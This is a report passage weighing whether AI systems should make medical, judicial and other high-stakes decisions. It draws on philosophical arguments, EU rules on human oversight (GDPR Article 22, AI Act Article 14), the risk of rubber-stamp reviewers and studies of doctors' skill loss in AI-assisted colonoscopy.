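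She still has a choice even if no doctor reviews the referral, because the AI can only offer her an appointment. A hospital could therefore protect much of what Weizenbaum cared about by letting patients refuse, ask questions and speak to someone. His point about unacceptable grounds applies more to some decisions than to others. An AI that refers a patient because of her weight loss and blood count is using the same grounds as a doctor would. But many people would reject a court's decision to lengthen a man's sentence because he resembles other people who reoffended, however accurate the prediction was.

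The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith drew a related distinction between reckoning and judgement in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He used "reckoning" for what computers do, which is skilled calculation with representations of the world. Judgement, for him, is deliberation grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action, and it requires caring about the difference between a representation and the thing it represents. Suppose a clerk enters a 62-year-old patient's age as 26, and a risk calculator returns a very low risk. The calculator has no stake in whether the record is accurate, but a good doctor would look at the patient and notice the mistake.

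Smith claimed that existing approaches to AI weren't producing judgement, not that no machine could ever have it. An LLM agent might well notice that a 26-year-old with four grandchildren is unusual and query the age. If it caught such errors more often than doctors did, the patient would be safer with the agent, whether or not it cared. Smith also worried that people impressed by reckoning would come to expect nothing more of one another. By his standard, a doctor who signs a list without thinking about the patients isn't exercising judgement either, so requiring a human decider doesn't guarantee judgement.

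### Moral knowledge and predicted judgements

Others think machines lack something that people gain from the way they learn morality. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?*, DeVita argues that every high-stakes decision has a factual side and a moral side, which concerns how to treat people and what we owe them. His example is an emergency department overwhelmed after a motorway pile-up. The doctors keep moving between the two sides, revising their plans as patients worsen or new ones arrive. He thinks this mixture is too complex for a machine to compute.

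He also thinks people learn to handle it through relationships, by seeing over many years how their conduct affects others. This gives them what he calls relational moral knowledge, which is closer to a set of dispositions than a list of facts. A machine has no such relationships, so he thinks it can't acquire this knowledge.

The claim about complexity is a prediction, and it would be false if a machine sorted the injured better than doctors do. DeVita's evidence includes a case report of a man who poisoned himself with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT, and lawsuits over a suicide and a killing. The report and the allegations are serious, but they concern particular chatbots and can't show what every machine must lack. The claim about relationships is harder to test. Even if it is true, it may not settle who should decide, because a machine might predict the judgements of people with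 moral knowledge.

DeVita takes up this objection, drawing on the philosophers Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua August Skorburg. They propose asking people which features should determine who gets a donated kidney. Age, health and time on the waiting list seem relevant, race and religion don't, and people disagree about a history of alcohol abuse. Researchers would correct these judgements for known biases, then train a system on them to predict what people would say if they weren't prejudiced or confused.

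DeVita replies that people often break their own rules for good reasons, so their past judgements may not carry over to new situations. That is a real difficulty. But statistical prediction doesn't require people to be consistent, and Centaur predicted many inconsistent choices. DeVita also cites evidence that people change their behaviour when they know they are training an AI. His better reply is that correctly predicting people's judgements doesn't make those judgements right, and that somebody must first decide whose judgements to use.

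Even complete agreement about which features matter would leave their weights open. Suppose a kidney would give one patient 8 more years of life and another 20, and they have waited six years and one year respectively. If each year of waiting counts as much as $w$ years of life gained, the first patient should get the kidney only if

$$8 + 6w > 20 + w$$

which means $w$ must be above 2.4. No amount of medical data will reveal the right value of $w$. A surgeon who chooses between the two patients has to weigh them as well, though, and she may use one weight on Monday and another on Friday without noticing. DeVita's argument therefore supports having people set the weights openly. It gives less support to having a doctor reconsider them for every kidney.

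### Questions of fact and questions of value

In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) would leave questions of fact, such as whether a tumour is cancerous, to humans or machines, whichever are demonstrably more accurate. He expects the best AI eventually to beat human–AI teams at such questions, as happened in chess. But he thinks people will keep decisions that have no factual answer, such as what immigration policy to adopt or whether one neighbour's wish to play music outweighs another's wish for quiet. They might agree on rules, let machines apply them and decide the hard cases themselves.

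Most important decisions mix the two kinds of question. In DeVita's emergency department, suppose one operating theatre is free and two patients need it.

| | Chance of survival if they wait | Chance of survival if they go first | Years of life ahead if they survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver, aged 75 | 10% | 60% | 10 |
| Girl, aged 12 | 40% | 80% | 70 |

A hospital that wants to save the most lives should operate on the driver before the girl, because surgery raises his chance of survival by 50 percentage points and hers by 40. If it wants to save the most years of life, it should operate on the girl first, because she gains 28 years on average and he gains five. An AI could estimate every number in the table better than any doctor, but those estimates wouldn't determine which aim the hospital should adopt.

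The hospital could settle the question in advance by adopting an aim, after consulting the public, and letting the machine apply it. This may be fairer than leaving the decision to whichever doctor is on duty, who has 40 seconds to decide and may have a daughter the same age as the girl. Cases the rule-makers didn't foresee are harder. For example, the driver might be conscious and ask the surgeons to take the girl first. An AI could understand the request, but nobody has told it whether the request should count, so the case should go back to a person.

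Sentencing depends more on value judgements. An algorithm may predict better than a judge whether a man will reoffend, although even that prediction usually relies on arrest records, which depend partly on where the police patrol. Whether his sentence should reflect crimes he might commit is a separate question, and people who think punishment should fit the crime already committed will ignore the prediction. No later event will show that four years was correct and three was wrong. It is unclear what it would mean for a machine to decide better on the part of a sentence that depends on values, so accuracy can't be a reason to let it decide that part.

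Deciding whether to refer a patient is more like detecting a tumour than sentencing an offender. Once NICE has set the threshold, the decision depends mostly on a prediction, along with the patient's wishes. But a reader of Schneier's essay doubted that even good predictions always settle the matter, because a society could find deaths caused by self-driving cars less acceptable than deaths caused by human drivers, even if there were fewer of them. People are entitled to that preference, but they should know how many more people would die because of it.

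### Who answers for the decision

The Vatican and many secular writers agree that someone must be responsible for a choice that harms people, and that a machine can't be. If an AI wrongly sends a patient home, somebody has to explain what happened, compensate her and keep it from happening again. Weizenbaum feared that officials would deny responsibility for the results of large computer systems that nobody understood anymore.

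Company law offers a guide to what taking responsibility involves. Langenbucher (2024), in *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, explains that directors may take advice but must "own" their decisions. In one German case, an executive board followed a lawyer's advice on raising capital, and courts later declared the method illegal. The court rejected the board members' defence that they had trusted him in good faith, because they should have used their own knowledge and experience to check whether his advice was plausible.

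Langenbucher thinks such a check is much harder with an opaque AI. Directors can question a lawyer until they follow his reasoning, but they may not know which variables produced an AI's forecast or how likely it is to be wrong. A doctor who receives only the words "don't refer" is in a similar position.

A hospital can also check an AI system by running it on thousands of past patients and comparing its answers with what happened to them, which no company can do with a lawyer's opinion on a single deal. Doctors already rely on blood tests without repeating the chemistry, because the laboratory tests its machines and takes responsibility for them. Responsibility for referrals could work the same way, with the hospital's managers responsible for the decision to install the AI and for monitoring it.

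Requiring a person to sign off on a machine's decisions can even weaken responsibility. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A doctor who had five seconds to review each referral would be in that position.

### What European law requires

Two EU laws set different requirements for human involvement. One is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under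 the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. These decisions may use health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and only with suitable safeguards. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article.

Article 14 of the AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, with the aim of preventing or reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and its setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to:

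- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it safely.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

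These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include emergency triage and assistance to judges. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which would probably include a referral system, it is 2 August 2028. (The UK, where the GP in this report's example works, has its own data-protection law, and Parliament loosened its rules on automated decisions in 2025.)

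Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the two laws to a gate and a switch. With a gate, nothing happens until a person contributes, as when a doctor must approve each referral, whereas a switch lets a person stop or change a system that runs by default. Lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a gate unless an exception applies, while Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 concerns the switch. An agent that books referrals unprompted could therefore satisfy Article 14 if trained staff could intervene effectively, but might still breach Article 22 if it turned patients away with no person involved.

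### A reviewer who almost always agrees

A doctor who approves every referral without reading it is still a gate by Baum and Laux's definition, because no appointment is made until she approves it. They add that oversight requires information, ability and authority as well as a causal position. European data-protection authorities say that a decision still falls under Article 22 of the GDPR if the human involvement is only a token gesture. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

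How often a reviewer agrees with an AI is a poor measure of whether she is using her own judgement. Suppose an AI gets 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no referral decisions right. A careful doctor catches 40 of the 50 errors and wrongly overrules 10 correct answers, so she agrees with the AI 95% of the time and raises its accuracy to 98%. A careless colleague who overrules 50 cases at random also agrees 95% of the time, but lowers its accuracy to about 90%. If the AI were nearly perfect, an excellent reviewer would hardly ever disagree with it.

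It matters whether the doctor would have objected to a wrong answer. Baum and Laux make a similar point about a supervisor who watches a system and rightly leaves it alone, but would have stopped a bad decision. A hospital can test for this by adding invented records with known errors to the doctor's queue and counting how many she catches. If she catches most of them, she is exercising judgement even on a day when she agrees with everything, but if she catches almost none, her approval just adds delay and someone to blame.

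### Keeping the skill to disagree

A reviewer can catch errors only while she still knows how to do the task, and regular use of AI may erode that knowledge. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting polyps in late 2021. The software then switched on or off automatically according to the date. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before the software arrived with those done on AI-free days in about the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations after the change.

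Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they began using AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, in examinations done without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. But the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

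The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and these patients may have differed from earlier ones. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, which would also happen if their early rates had been high by chance. Zhou (2025) adds in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that it is unclear whether all the later patients were randomly assigned to examinations without AI. The researchers also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find.

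A later trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, did not find the same loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The researchers counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the Norwegian rates below aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

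| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last, but the trial can't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to roughly 23%, and some of the less experienced ones did very few examinations in the last phase. They also had many months of practice in between, which could have hidden a decline. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegians had stopped. If so, any loss may be temporary. In October 2026 *Augmentation or erosion?* still counted only the Polish study as direct evidence of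 lost skill in medicine.

The Polish figures also complicate the assumption that the machine does better. After the software was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with AI and 22.4% without it, but they had found them in 28.4% before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials may have overstated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance it had already weakened. Zhou replies that one would have to check whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before. She cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the detection rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. Even if AI helps doctors find more growths, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that it reduces bowel-cancer cases or deaths.

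Whether lost skill matters depends on what people still need it for. Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, notes that an adult who can already add loses nothing by using a calculator, but a child who hasn't learned to add may never learn. If a referral system were always available and always better, hospitals could accept doctors losing some of their skill, as most of us accept being slow at long division. But a hospital that relies on doctors to catch the system's errors, or to take over when it fails, needs them to stay in practice. Regular AI-free days may not be enough, because the Polish doctors already did nearly half their examinations without AI, and their detection rate in those examinations still fell.
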